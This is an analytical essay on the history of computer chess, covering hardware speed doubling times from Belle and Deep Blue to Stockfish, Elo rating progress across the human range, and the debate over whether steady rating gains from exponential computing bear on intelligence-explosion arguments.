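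In 1985 Hsu began fitting a refined version of Belle's move generator onto a single chip. Hsu and colleagues recalled in 1990 that it could process up to two million moves a second, ten times as many as Hitech's 64 chips together. The first program that used it examined only 50,000 positions a second, because an ordinary workstation did the rest of the work. A year later ChipTest reached 400,000 to 500,000 positions a second, mainly because a dedicated controller ran most of the search and made better use of the chip.

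The Deep Blue chip, whose design Hsu and colleagues described in 1995, performed all the main tasks of a chess program. Its move generator was a grid of 64 cells, one for each square of the board, and the wiring between them encoded the rules of chess. One part of the evaluation function added up the values of the pieces on their squares in a single clock cycle. A slower part, which took about ten cycles, assessed features such as king safety, trapped pieces and pawn structure. The chip skipped the slower part when one side was so far ahead that these details could not matter, and in deep searches it needed that part for only about 15% of positions.

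The 1997 version of the chip took an average of about ten clock cycles per position. A cycle lasted 40 to 50 billionths of a second, so one chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the same work on one position. By that estimate, one chip matched a supercomputer running 100 billion instructions a second.

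Nobody can say precisely how much ordinary computing power Deep Blue was equivalent to, because the two estimates of instructions per position differ by a factor of at least 13, or nearly four doublings. In 1995 the team assumed only 2,000 to 3,000, compared with the other estimate of "up to 40,000". The team added chess knowledge to the chip after 1995, and 40,000 is an upper limit, which may explain part of the gap.

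### One program on home computers

Home computers give a steadier record, and one program can run on all of them. Hippke collected published speeds for Stockfish 8 on processors from different years, choosing models that cost less than $1,000.

| Year | Processor | Positions per second | Years per doubling since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 386DX, 33 MHz | 1,000 | – |
| 1995 | Pentium, 75 MHz | 6,200 | 2.3 |
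| 1999 | Pentium III, 500 MHz | 127,000 | 0.9 |
| 2021 | AMD 5950X | 71.5 million | 2.4 |

Over the whole period, speed doubled 16.1 times in 32 years, or once every 2.0 years. Growth in the late 1990s looks very fast partly because the 1995 entry, a 75 MHz Pentium, was slow for its time. By February 1996 the chess program Fritz was running on a 150 MHz Pentium. If the 1995 entry were twice as fast, speed would have doubled every 1.7 years before it and every 1.2 years after it, which is still a clear acceleration. The pace has slowed more recently. Hippke's separate figures for 2013 and 2021, which he used to compare versions of Stockfish, imply a doubling every 2.7 years.

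The fastest machines improved more quickly than home computers. A forum member who replied to Don remembered a home chess computer from about 1988 that examined about 2,000 positions a second, close to the speed of the Cyber 176 twelve years earlier. Fritz reached 170,000 on its Pentium in 1996, sixteen years after Belle reached 160,000. In 2021, twenty-four years after Deep Blue's victory, Stockfish 8 on a good home computer still examined about a third as many positions a second as Deep Blue had.

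### Programs that do more work per position

These comparisons mix different programs, and some programs do much more computing per position than others. On mid-1990s Pentiums, Fritz searches about 1,100 positions a second per megahertz, compared with 230 for Crafty and 80 for Stockfish 8. Stockfish does more work on each position, and its developers wrote it for 64-bit processors, so it runs slowly on the older 32-bit chips. The nearly 14-fold gap between Fritz and Stockfish is equivalent to more than seven years of progress in home computers.

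This distorts any record that switches programs, but not Hippke's doubling time, because he used the same program throughout. From Fritz on its 1996 Pentium to Stockfish 8 on the 2021 processor, speed appears to double only once every 2.9 years. Newer programs used part of the extra computing power for better evaluation, so positions per second grew more slowly than the hardware improved. Thompson and colleagues' record also switches programs, so its doubling time of 2.15 years may understate how fast the hardware improved.

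Better programming can distort the record in the other direction, making hardware growth look faster than it was. DarkThought, a program that ran on Alpha workstation processors, examined 20,000 to 40,000 positions a second on a 275 MHz model in 1995 and 1996, and 200,000 on a 500 MHz model by July 1997. Its speed rose at least fivefold while the clock rate less than doubled. Much of the gain came from better software, as its programmers had rewritten the move generator and the main data structures. A list of positions per second does not separate such gains from those due to faster hardware.

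Even on the same computer, a program's speed depends on the position. DarkThought typically searched 200,000 positions per second in the middle of a game, but peaked at more than 650,000 in endgames, when few pieces remain. A comparison of one program's peak speed with another's typical speed could easily be off by a factor of three.

### Twice the processors or twice the speed

A chess computer can examine twice as many positions if its processor is twice as fast or if it has twice as many processors, but the faster processor helps more. Grace quotes the usual rule among chess programmers that doubling the processor's speed adds 60 rating points and doubling the number of processors adds 40.

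Alpha-beta pruning explains most of the difference, because it uses the results of earlier moves to skip later ones. If a second processor starts on the second candidate move while the first processor is still working on the first, it doesn't yet have the first move's result to compare with, so it examines replies that a single processor would have skipped. Processors also lose time waiting for each other to finish.

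Positions per second doesn't show all of the waste from using several processors. Crafty examined about 70,000 positions a second on a Pentium Pro and about 300,000 on a computer with four of them, slightly more than four times as many. Under the rule that Grace quotes, doubling the number of processors twice would add 80 rating points, whereas a single processor four times as fast would add 120. Many of the extra positions were ones that a single fast processor would never have examined.

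Chess computers lose a larger share of their theoretical speed as the number of processors grows. Deep Thought 2's 14 processors could each search 500,000 positions a second, or 7 million in total, but the machine achieved 3 to 5 million. Deep Blue's 480 chips sustained only a fifth of their theoretical peak. The team had planned for 30% with about twice as many chips.

Thirty workstation processors controlled the 480 chips, 16 each. In a typical 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies and distributed the resulting positions among all thirty, which searched the next four. The chips searched the last four plies and then followed any captures. The chips therefore searched more than 99% of the positions, while software controlled two-thirds of the depth and could choose which lines to search more deeply.

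Home computers now have many cores too. The 2021 processor in Hippke's series has 16, where the 1999 one had a single core, so four of the series' 16.1 doublings came from adding cores. If each of those counts as two-thirds of a doubling, based on the 40 and 60 points, the total falls to 14.8 and the doubling time rises from 2.0 years to 2.2. In the Stockfish project's test, eight cores gave about four-fifths of the gain from eight times as much thinking time, which would make the doubling time 2.1 years. Either way, the correction is small over the full 32 years but larger for recent progress. Speed per core rose only about 35-fold between 1999 and 2021, or one doubling every 4.3 years.

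### Cheaper computing and larger budgets

A chess machine can also become faster because its builders spend more money. The growth in speed has two parts:

growth in speed = growth in speed per dollar × growth in spending

Thompson and colleagues tried to separate them. Standard price indexes for computers did not come close to fitting the chess systems whose costs they knew, so they built an index from the costs of the systems themselves. It changes by about 48% a year, which makes sense as growth in computing per dollar. The paper describes the changes as falling costs, but its matching figure for Go is 117% a year, and no price can fall by more than 100%. At 48% growth a year, computing per dollar for chess doubles every 1.8 years, close to the 2.0 years from Hippke's home computers.

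Growth of 48% a year in computing per dollar would have made chess computers about 3,800 times faster between 1976 and 1997. The fastest machines became 77,000 times faster. The remaining factor of 20 must come from larger budgets and from special hardware that delivered more speed for the same money.

For most of that period, special hardware seems to have mattered more. In 1982 Belle, which cost $17,000, beat Cray Blitz running on a $10 million supercomputer. The parts for ChipTest were worth no more than $1,000, and Deep Thought began with about $5,000. These sums leave out most of the real cost, including the builders' time and the making of the chips, which a US defence research agency paid for. Even so, the fastest chess machines of the 1980s were not the most expensive. Large budgets became important again with Deep Blue, which combined special chips with an IBM supercomputer.

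IBM could have built a much faster machine. Its largest supercomputers of the same type had more than 4,000 processors, while Deep Blue had 30, and Hsu wrote that anyone willing to spend the money could use the same chips to build a machine over a hundred times as fast. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years of progress in home computers. Hsu also estimated that a finer manufacturing process and a new design would let one chip examine about 30 million positions a second, at least twelve times as many as before. He thought a desktop computer or even a laptop with such a chip might beat the world champion.

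After the 1997 match there was much less reason to pay for speed. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of chess systems peaked with Deep Blue's two matches against Kasparov and then fell. Deep Fritz ran on a personal computer when it played the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006. It examined 8 million positions a second, one twenty-fifth as many as Deep Blue, according to the Fandom chess wiki's article on Deep Blue.

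Changing budgets help explain why speed grew by an average of only 38% a year over the whole record. If speed per dollar grew by 48% a year, spending on a typical system must have fallen by about 7% a year between 1957 and 2019. That is plausible because the record begins with a mainframe and ends with software for ordinary processors, although spending rose steeply in the years leading up to Deep Blue. However, the two growth rates may come from different sets of machines, because Thompson and colleagues did not have costs for every system.

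### Which doubling time to use

| Measure | Period | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest chess machine | 1976–1997 | 1.3 |
| Fastest general-purpose supercomputer running chess | 1976–1994 | 1.6 |
| Speed per dollar of chess systems | Years with known costs | 1.8 |
| Stockfish 8 on home computers | 1989–2021 | 2.0 |
| The same, adjusted for multiple cores | 1989–2021 | 2.1–2.2 |
| Average chess program | 1957–2019 | 2.15 |

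The 1.3-year figure is the right one for estimating when the first machine would reach a given speed during those two decades, but it is not a reliable guide to much earlier or later periods. Builders can switch from ordinary processors to special chips only once, and after that, gains have to come from better chips or more of them. The pace also depended on a few small teams, and for several years after Belle, nobody built a faster machine.

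The home-computer figures are a better guide to the strength available at a fixed price. Two years per doubling of speed is a reasonable round number for 1989 to 2021, or slightly longer if the gain in playing strength per doubling comes from single-core tests. Two years is too optimistic for the period after 2013.

Thompson and colleagues calculated the average doubling time of 2.15 years from 43 programs on everything from mainframes to personal computers, so it doesn't describe progress among the fastest machines or at a fixed budget. A typical program was about six times faster or slower than the trend line. If the line starts in 1957, it reaches 1.1 million positions a second in 1997, so Deep Blue was about 180 times faster than the trend, or some 16 years ahead of it. Given the standard error of the growth rate, the doubling time could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 2.5 years.

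This average still fits best with the baseline's 73 points per doubling, because both come from the same record. Combining the 73 points with the fastest machines' doubling time of 1.3 years would imply a gain of 56 points a year, but Thompson and colleagues found that ratings rose by 37.6 points a year.

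## Where the human range starts and ends, and when computers crossed it

The baseline predicts that computers would take forty years to climb from club player to champion. Computers have made that climb, so the prediction can be checked if both ends can be dated. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the longer climb from beginner to champion at about 49 years. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the history of AI progress, and the page's main author, Katja Grace, also wrote the survey of algorithmic progress.

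AI Impacts starts the human range at a rating of 800 and relies on Moravec's chart, which shows a program already playing at that level in 1957. For the top of the range, it uses the Swedish rating list, on which Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 in 2006, higher than any human rating before or since.

The starting date is the less certain of the two. Moravec named no source for his early ratings. L. Stephen Coles, who drew a similar chart, gave none either, and he put a machine above 1000 in about 1950, several years before any computer played a complete game. AI Impacts considers Moravec more reliable. The program rated 800 is probably Alex Bernstein's, the first that could play a whole game. If the rating is right, computers played like human beginners as soon as they could play a whole game. AI Impacts doubts the details and concludes only that reaching beginner level did not take decades.

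*Computers and Chess*, a chronology on chess.com, reports that Bernstein's program took eight minutes to search four plies. It also reports that in 1958 another program became the first to beat a person, a secretary who had learned the rules an hour before the game. A rating of 800 may therefore be too high for programs of that period.

The end date depends on what counts as passing the champion. Counting Deep Blue's 1997 victory as the end would shorten the climb to 40 years. AI Impacts rejects that date because winning the match does not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. But its *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the same match as the moment when chess programs became superhuman. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke chose 2005, when Shredder 9 passed the best humans on the Swedish list.

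### Milestones and the pace between them

Some of the ratings in the next table come from tournaments, and others are little better than guesses. MacHack's rating comes from a 2011 compilation by Luke Muehlhauser, an AI researcher. Prost puts it at around 1500 in the mid-1960s, and Grace traces Muehlhauser's entry for 1965 to a Computer Museum report. The main source for the machines from Chess 4.7 to Deep Blue is *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* by Regan, a computer scientist and international master.

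| Year | Program | Rating | Evidence | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | 800 | Moravec's chart, without a source | – |
| 1965 | MacHack | 1500 | Muehlhauser's compilation | 88 |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2190 | 1.5 points out of 6 against David Levy, rated 2380 | 53 |
| 1981 | Cray Blitz | 2200 | First master rating, provisional | 3 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2552 | American tournament rating | 50 |
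| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2860 | 3.5 points out of 6 against Kasparov | 34 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | Swedish list, mostly games between programs | 5 |

The apparent standstill between 1978 and 1981 comes from relying on a single match. Levy's six games make Chess 4.7 look almost as strong as a master, but Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko's 1982 rating chart put its successor, Chess 4.9, at only 2050. If the table used 2050 for 1978, the pace would be 42 points a year before that date and 50 after it.

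Over longer stretches, progress through the middle of the climb was very steady, with programs gaining 44 rating points a year from MacHack to Cray Blitz and 41 a year from Cray Blitz to Deep Blue. The whole stretch, from 1500 to 2860, took 32 years.

The earliest and latest years do not fit this pace. The gain of 88 points a year before 1965 could reflect real progress, since programmers discovered alpha-beta pruning in 1958, or it could mean that Moravec's rating of 800 for Bernstein's program is too low. A rating of 1150 would reduce the pace to 44 points a year, but nothing else suggests that the program played so well. Progress nearly stopped after 1997 because IBM retired Deep Blue, and programs on slower home computers took its place.

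Regan also rated the machines by the quality of their moves, regardless of who won. He judged the moves with Rybka 3 and compared the results with thousands of games by people rated between 1600 and 2700. This gives ratings of 2120 for Chess 4.7 in 1978, 2265 for Cray Blitz in 1983, 2780 for Deep Thought in 1988 and 2850 for Deep Blue in 1997, an average rise of 38 points a year. The agreement with the table is encouraging, but the margins of error run from 190 to 490 points either way, and Deep Thought's rating ranged from 2265 to 2955 in different events of the same year.

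### The long series

Several people have drawn a single line through the history of computer chess, and their slopes differ by about a third.

| Series | Period | Points a year | Years for 1,350 points | Years for 2,050 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser | 1965–2011 | 37 | 37 | 55 |
| Coles | 1960–1994 | 40 | 34 | 51 |
| Moravec | 1956–1997 | 46 | 29 | 44 |
| Swedish list | 1985–2007 | 50 | 27 | 41 |

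These four measurements are not independent. According to Grace, Muehlhauser took most of his ratings up to Deep Blue from Moravec and the later ones from the Swedish list. If Moravec's early numbers are wrong, both series are wrong in the same way. Moravec's chart also has a kink at the end. Regan points out that ratings rise in an almost straight line with search depth up to Deep Thought 2, near 2700, but that Deep Blue, at 2700 to 2750, lies well below the line.

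The Swedish list rises fastest partly because it followed machines that people could buy. It began in 1984 with the Novag Super Constellation, a home chess computer, at 1631, when Cray Blitz and Belle already had master ratings. It reached 2902 with Rybka 22 years later, a rise of 1,271 points, or 58 a year. The best machines of any kind took 25 years to go from 2200 to the same 2902, or 28 points a year. Nearly half of the rise on the Swedish list was therefore home computers catching up with research machines. The rise was steady, though. The largest sudden jump that AI Impacts found between 1984 and 2018 came in 2008 and equaled four years of ordinary progress.

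About 40 points a year is a better figure than 50 for the best program of each period, and it is close to the 37.6 that Thompson and colleagues fitted to their own data.

### Why ratings from machine games do not transfer to people

A rating predicts results only against the group of players that produced it. Robert Hyatt remarked that monkeys who played only other monkeys could have ratings above 2800. Laight (1999), in *Re: Chess Tiger - Is It Really 2696 ELO?*, replied by quoting the Swedish association, which accepted the principle. Its members had played several hundred serious games against people to set the general level of its list. That level reflected Swedish ratings, and American ratings ran about 50 points higher.

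The ratings came to depend on few games against people. Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, quotes the association's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, on this history. From 1991 to 2000 the level of the list was based on 337 games played against Swedish players in 1991 or earlier. In August 2000 the association lowered every rating by 100 points, after comparing the list with about 100 recent games between computers and people with an average rating below 2400. Rybka's 2902 in 2006 thus depends on a long chain of games between machines that starts from human opponents rated some 500 points lower.

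The association had made similar corrections before. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* lists six between 1985 and 1989. Including the one in 2000, all seven lowered the ratings, by a total of about 280 points. Some may have corrected a wrong starting level rather than later drift. But if 1631 is the figure as first published in 1984, the machines' results against each other implied a rise of about 1,550 points by 2006, or 70 a year. In 2003, the chess statistician Jeff Sonas also found a rise of 70 points a year in the list, and attributed 40 to hardware and 30 to software. He argued that computers were clearly not gaining on people that fast.

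Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, objected that subtracting a constant would not solve the problem. Programs share their main strengths, such as short-range tactics, so a slightly better program beats a weaker one more often than their results against people would suggest. The list therefore rates the top programs too high and the bottom ones too low. Sonas added that searching 17 moves deep instead of 15 matters less against people, who don't look nearly that far ahead.

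Sonas's figures support them over a short period. The top of the Swedish list rose by 200 points in roughly three years after the correction of 2000, while the performance of top computers against people rose by only 62 between 1998–2000 and 2001–2003. Including the earlier rise from 2444 in 1995–1997 to 2647 in 1998–2000, the computers gained about 265 points against people in six years, or 44 a year, which matches the long-run pace.

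Games against people do not give a program one fixed rating either. Sonas (2003), in *Computers vs computers and humans*, describes two tournaments in Argentina in which Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10. The first result corresponded to a rating of about 2740 and the second to 2620, because the opponents in the second event were 120 points weaker. He also found that computers generally did worse than their ratings predicted against much weaker people and better than predicted against players above 2600. For the same reason, a champion's rating may not hold against machines. Chrilly Donninger, who wrote Brutus, one of the programs Sonas had rated, raised this issue in his reply, *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?* (2003).

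A contributor to *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)* (2020), a forum thread among engine testers, estimated the size of the distortion. He thought that computer lists stretch differences above 2600 by a factor of about 1.5. Between 1900 and 2600, he found that human ratings spread more widely than computer ones. He based his estimate on other lists, but applying it to the Swedish one would lower Rybka's rating from 2902 to about 2800, 50 points below Kasparov's best. The rating list is therefore not enough to support the 2006 date.

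### When machines passed the champion

Deep Blue's six games against Kasparov are too few to settle which of them was stronger. Deep Blue won two, drew three and lost one, which gives it an estimated lead of 58 rating points. If Kasparov had drawn the last game instead of losing it, the estimated lead would be zero, and if he had won it, he would be 58 points ahead. The 95% interval for Deep Blue's strength runs from about 140 points below Kasparov to 310 above.

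Kasparov also seems to have played below his usual strength in the 1997 match. Regan's analysis of his moves gives a rating of only 2585, with a margin of 260 points. Long matches also appear to suit computers. Sonas found that they scored better against people as a match went on, but not as a tournament went on, and he suspected that fatigue was the cause.

Machines did not pull ahead over the next few years. In *Man vs Machine*, Sonas (2003) estimated that top grandmasters had been about 300 points stronger than computers a decade earlier. In recent results between leading programs and players rated 2700 or more, he found seven drawn matches in a row. Kasparov drew another match, against X3D Fritz, a few weeks later. Sonas did not believe that computers would inevitably surpass the best humans.

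They did so within about two years. In Regan's records, three programs scored 8.5 out of 12 against grandmasters in Bilbao in 2004, and 8 out of 12 the following year. In 2005 Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware, beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams by 5.5 to 0.5, which corresponds to a lead of more than 400 rating points. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, the world champion, by 4 to 2 in 2006. Each of these contests was as short as Deep Blue's, but together they are clear evidence that the computers were stronger.

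The year 2006 is a good date for the start of computers' lasting superiority, though Rybka's rating is the weakest part of the evidence. A computer first won a match against the world champion in 1997, but nobody tested that machine again. The gap between the two dates reflects IBM's decision to stop more than the difficulty of gaining the last few rating points.

### What the endpoints do to the answer

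The starting level matters more than the choice between 1997 and 2006. The table compares the baseline's prediction, at about 34 points a year, with the historical record.

| Climb to 2850 | Points | Baseline prediction | Actual, ending in 1997 | Actual, ending in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From beginner (800) | 2,050 | 60 years | 40 years | 49 years |
| From club player (1500) | 1,350 | 40 years | 32 years | 41 years |
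| From master (2200) | 650 | 19 years | 16 years | 25 years |

For club players and masters, the baseline falls between the two actual figures. From beginner level, it predicts too slow a climb, almost entirely because it predicts 21 years for the first 700 points, which took eight years on Moravec's and Muehlhauser's ratings. Those ratings are the least reliable in the record, so the climb from club level is the better test.

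The bottom of the human range is also partly a convention. Regan puts an adult beginner at 600, which would add another 200 points, or six years at the baseline's pace. He cites László Mérő, a Hungarian writer on thinking, who measured the depth of chess by dividing human players into 200-point classes. Mérő counted 11 or 14 classes, a range of 2,200 or 2,800 points.

Officials can change the range without anyone playing differently. A plan drawn up for FIDE compressed the ratings between 1000 and 2000 into the space between 1400 and 2000. If the compression is even, a club player rated 1500 moves up to 1700, and the gap to the champion shrinks from 1,350 points to 1,150. The baseline would then give 34 years instead of 40 for the same improvement in play, so historical comparisons should use the old scale.

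The top of the range varies less. Bobby Fischer's highest rating was 2785 and Carlsen's was 2882, a difference of 97 points, or about three years of computer progress. AI Impacts adds that the human record is probably higher than it would have been without computers, because the best players learn from them.

### The distance today

Carlsen's current rating of 2804 is only 12 points above Fabiano Caruana's and Hikaru Nakamura's, according to ChessBase. Stockfish 18's rating of 3665 in the longest games on the Computer Chess Index is 861 points above Carlsen's, and Stockfish 19 is stronger.

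The lead varies from list to list. Stockfish 18 is rated 4103 in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026), nearly 1,300 points above Carlsen, but that list covers fast games of Fischer Random, in which the pieces' starting squares are shuffled. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) strongly advises readers to consult many lists. If computer lists do stretch differences above 2600 by half, the 861-point lead in ordinary chess would be about 500 points on the human scale, and Carlsen would score roughly 5 points in 100 games.

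## Whether steady rating gains from exponential computing count as slow progress

Chess programs took 32 to 41 years to climb from club player to champion, depending on the end date. Their ratings rose by a fairly steady number of points a year while computers became exponentially faster. Some people conclude that AI improves slowly however fast computing grows. Others answer that the climb looks slow only because of the chess rating scale.

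### Felten's argument from chess

In January 2018, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten argued on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy that steady rating gains from exponential computing count as slow progress. He was responding to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design an even better machine, and that this would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

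Felten pointed to a graph of chess ratings since the 1980s, which formed a nearly straight line. Computing power and the performance of algorithms had both grown exponentially over the same period. Exponential growth in the inputs had therefore produced only linear growth in what he called the natural measure of playing skill. If designing machines is like playing chess, a much more intelligent machine would be only slightly better at designing its successor. Felten expressed this by making the rate of improvement proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, I:

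dI/dt = k × log(I)

Intelligence at time T then grows roughly as T × log(T). It rises by a factor of 2.2 between T = 1,000 and T = 2,000, barely more than the doubling that linear growth would give.

Felten found it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he did not claim to know it. He concluded that people who predict an explosion must explain why machine design would be different. His argument is a reasonable answer to Good's "unquestionably", but it depends on rating points being the right unit for the output.

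### The same record on an exponential scale

Several readers objected that a linear rise in Elo rating is really an exponential rise in quality. The mathematics allows this. Statisticians have a scale called Bradley-Terry strength, which relates to the Elo rating as follows:

strength = 10^(rating / 400)

A player's expected score is their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, which gives the same predictions as the Elo formula. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a game to a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to their strength and a single draw decides the result. A 400-point rating lead means ten times as many tickets, so the stronger player wins 10 draws in 11, or 91%.

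On this scale, the 242 rating points that Thompson and colleagues found for each tenfold increase in speed become a multiplication by 10^(242/400), or about 4. In general,

strength is proportional to speed^(242/400), or speed^0.6

Each doubling of speed multiplies strength by about 1.5. With speed growing by 38% a year, strength grows by a little over 21% a year and doubles about every three and a half years.

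Strength still grows more slowly than speed in the baseline climb, where speed rises 380,000-fold and strength only about 2,370-fold. Changing the scale makes progress over time exponential, but it does not remove the diminishing returns to computing in the historical record. It can remove them for a single modern program, because any doubling of speed that adds more than 120 rating points more than doubles the program's strength. Houdini 3 made the same climb with a speedup of only 110 to 530 times, so its strength grew faster than its speed, although each doubling added fewer rating points than the last.

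Felten answered his readers in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. He accepted that the two scales yield identical predictions, and added that anyone can convert a linear measure into an exponential one, or the reverse. He argued for using the measure that best captures what people mean by skill. He chose the Elo rating because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate, and because the American federation's player classes each span 200 points.

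Elo ratings suit chess players, who want to predict the result of a game, because a 200-point lead predicts the same score at any level. But that does not make the step from 2650 to 2850 equal to the step from 1500 to 1700 for every other purpose. Sami Liedes, commenting on the post, went further and said that only the order of the players is real, so any number attached to it is arbitrary.

Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images a program gets wrong. He turned to such measures in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*. Error rates are ambiguous in the same way, though. Cutting errors from 10% to 1% prevents nine mistakes per hundred attempts, while cutting them from 1% to 0.1% prevents less than one. Yet both are tenfold reductions, and for some uses the second matters far more. A program that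 must get a thousand steps right in a row almost never succeeds with a 1% error rate per step, but succeeds 37% of the time with a 0.1% rate.

Felten also expected chess ratings to level off within a few years on either scale, because programs were approaching perfect play. He cited research by Regan, who estimated that perfect play would rate about 3600, and he put the best programs at 3400 to 3500. But Stockfish later gained 225 points on the Computer Chess Index between January 2020 and January 2026, on the same processor, and reached 3665. This gain refutes the forecast that ratings would soon level off. Regan's estimate could still be right, because ratings from different lists are not directly comparable.

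### What the scale changes and what it does not

The table describes the baseline climb in three ways. The last column gives a program's expected score in 100 games against a champion rated 2850.

| Years since the start | Rating | Strength relative to the start | Points per 100 games against the champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1500 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1838 | 7 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 2175 | 49 | 2 |
| 30 | 2513 | 340 | 12.5 |
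| 40 | 2850 | 2,370 | 50 |
| 50 | 3188 | 16,500 | 87.5 |

The rating rises steadily, strength grows faster and faster, and the score against the champion barely moves for twenty years before rising steeply and then levelling off. But the program matches the champion in year 40 in every column, because any scale that ranks players in the same order must give the same date. The number of years can also be calculated from either strength or rating. A 2,370-fold gain in strength takes log10(2,370) / 0.605, or 5.58, tenfold increases in speed, and so does a gain of 1,350 rating points at 242 points per tenfold increase.

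The scale does matter when forecasting the date with a straight line. In year 20, extending a line through the ratings gives the correct answer, another 20 years. A line through the strengths gives about 970 more years, and a line through the scores nearly 500. The best scale for forecasting is the one on which past progress has followed a straight line, which for chess is the Elo rating. This is a better reason to use Elo than the federation's classes are, but it applies only to forecasts of chess.

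Whether progress is "accelerating" depends on the scale and on what the word means. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, distinguishes absolute growth, the amount added each year, from relative growth, the percentage added. Strength that rises by 21% a year accelerates in the absolute sense but not in the relative sense. Ratings that rise by 34 points a year do not accelerate in the absolute sense, and their percentage growth is meaningless because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary.

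Most models of an intelligence explosion, Thorstad notes, involve hyperbolic growth, in which even the percentage rises until the curve becomes vertical. The chess record shows nothing like that on either scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard equation for such models, in which A is a system's capability:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Growth is hyperbolic if r is more than 1, exponential if r is exactly 1, and between linear and exponential if r is between 0 and 1. If the historical slope for chess on the strength scale, 0.605, replaces Felten's logarithm, capability grows roughly as T^2.5. It would rise nearly sixfold between T = 1,000 and T = 2,000, instead of 2.2-fold, but that is still not an explosion.

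### Goals with an upper limit

Fogelson and colleagues, including Neil Thompson, who also worked on the 242-point slope, use the two scales to ask whether AI developers who increase their computing budgets every year will stay ahead of those whose budgets are fixed. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms make both groups' effective computing grow exponentially, but it grows faster for the developers whose budgets rise.

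The paper calls a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the two groups eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if some gap remains. It proves that every measure with an upper limit is meek. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing, provided its growth is reasonably regular. Elo ratings that rise with the logarithm of computing are therefore mighty, and so is Bradley-Terry strength. The score against a fixed opponent is meek, since nobody can score more than 100%.

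Suppose two chess programs start at 2850, the champion's rating, and gain 242 points for every tenfold increase in speed. Each year, one program doubles its speed and the other gets 38% faster.

| Years | Faster program's rating lead | Its points per 100 games against the champion | Slower program's points per 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 89 | 73 |
| 10 | 390 | 98.5 | 87.5 |
| 20 | 780 | 99.98 | 98.0 |
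| 30 | 1,170 | almost 100 | 99.7 |

The faster program's rating lead keeps growing, so it would win more and more of the games between the two. But the difference in their chances of beating the champion peaks in the early years and has almost vanished by year 30.

A goal such as beating every human has an upper limit on any scale, because the required level stays roughly fixed and a program either reaches it or does not. Fogelson and colleagues observe that a budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion. More computing still helps a program win computer tournaments, where its opponents are also improving, but it no longer helps with beating humans. Perfect play would eventually put a ceiling on ratings too, so even on the Elo scale the gains from more computing would shrink.

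### From chess to a general rule

By 2010, people debating AI online had extended the chess pattern into a general rule that each doubling of resources adds about the same amount of capability. Adding two gigabytes of memory to a computer in 2010 felt much like adding half a megabyte in the late 1980s, because both roughly doubled the computer's memory. A programmer can write a noticeably better program in two years than in one, but one extra day makes no noticeable difference. Each step up in ability from worms to insects to vertebrates took many times more neurons. If the rule holds everywhere, a machine that improves itself must double its resources for each equal gain in capability.

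Most of these examples have no measured scale of capability, so calling the steps equal is a matter of judgement. Go has a scale, but its programs did not always gain equally from each doubling of computing power. Some of the strong Go programs of the 1990s relied on hand-written knowledge and gained nothing from a faster computer. Equal gains appeared only after programmers adopted new search methods in the late 2000s. Better algorithms can also make huge amounts of computing unnecessary. Factoring a particular 129-digit number was once estimated to take quadrillions of years, but new methods let people do it within two decades.

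Thorstad supports the sceptical side with better data, citing the chess results of Thompson and colleagues as evidence that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in any useful sense. He adds that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept hardware growing at the same pace only by spending far more on research.

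### Yudkowsky's case against extrapolating

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion but accepts that exponentially more computing gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in rating. He lists this among a dozen or so facts about growth, some of which suggest greater returns. For instance, world economic output has grown exponentially, and the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concludes that no single law covers all these facts, so nobody should pick one curve and apply it to AI.

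He objects to using the hardware curve mainly because the returns on computing keep changing as algorithms improve. He compares Deep Blue, which he puts at about 2700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, with Deep Rybka 3, rated 3202 on 2.4 billion. By these figures, the later program was some 500 points stronger with a fifth of the computing. His speed for Deep Blue cannot include its special chess chips, so the saving in computing was much larger than he suggests. The gap in strength was probably smaller, because Rybka's rating came from the Swedish list, which exaggerates differences between top programs.

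Language models are a current parallel. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of their measured efficiency gain may come from a few algorithmic changes that help more when developers train with more computing. If so, a curve measured with old algorithms would underestimate what the same computing can do with new ones.

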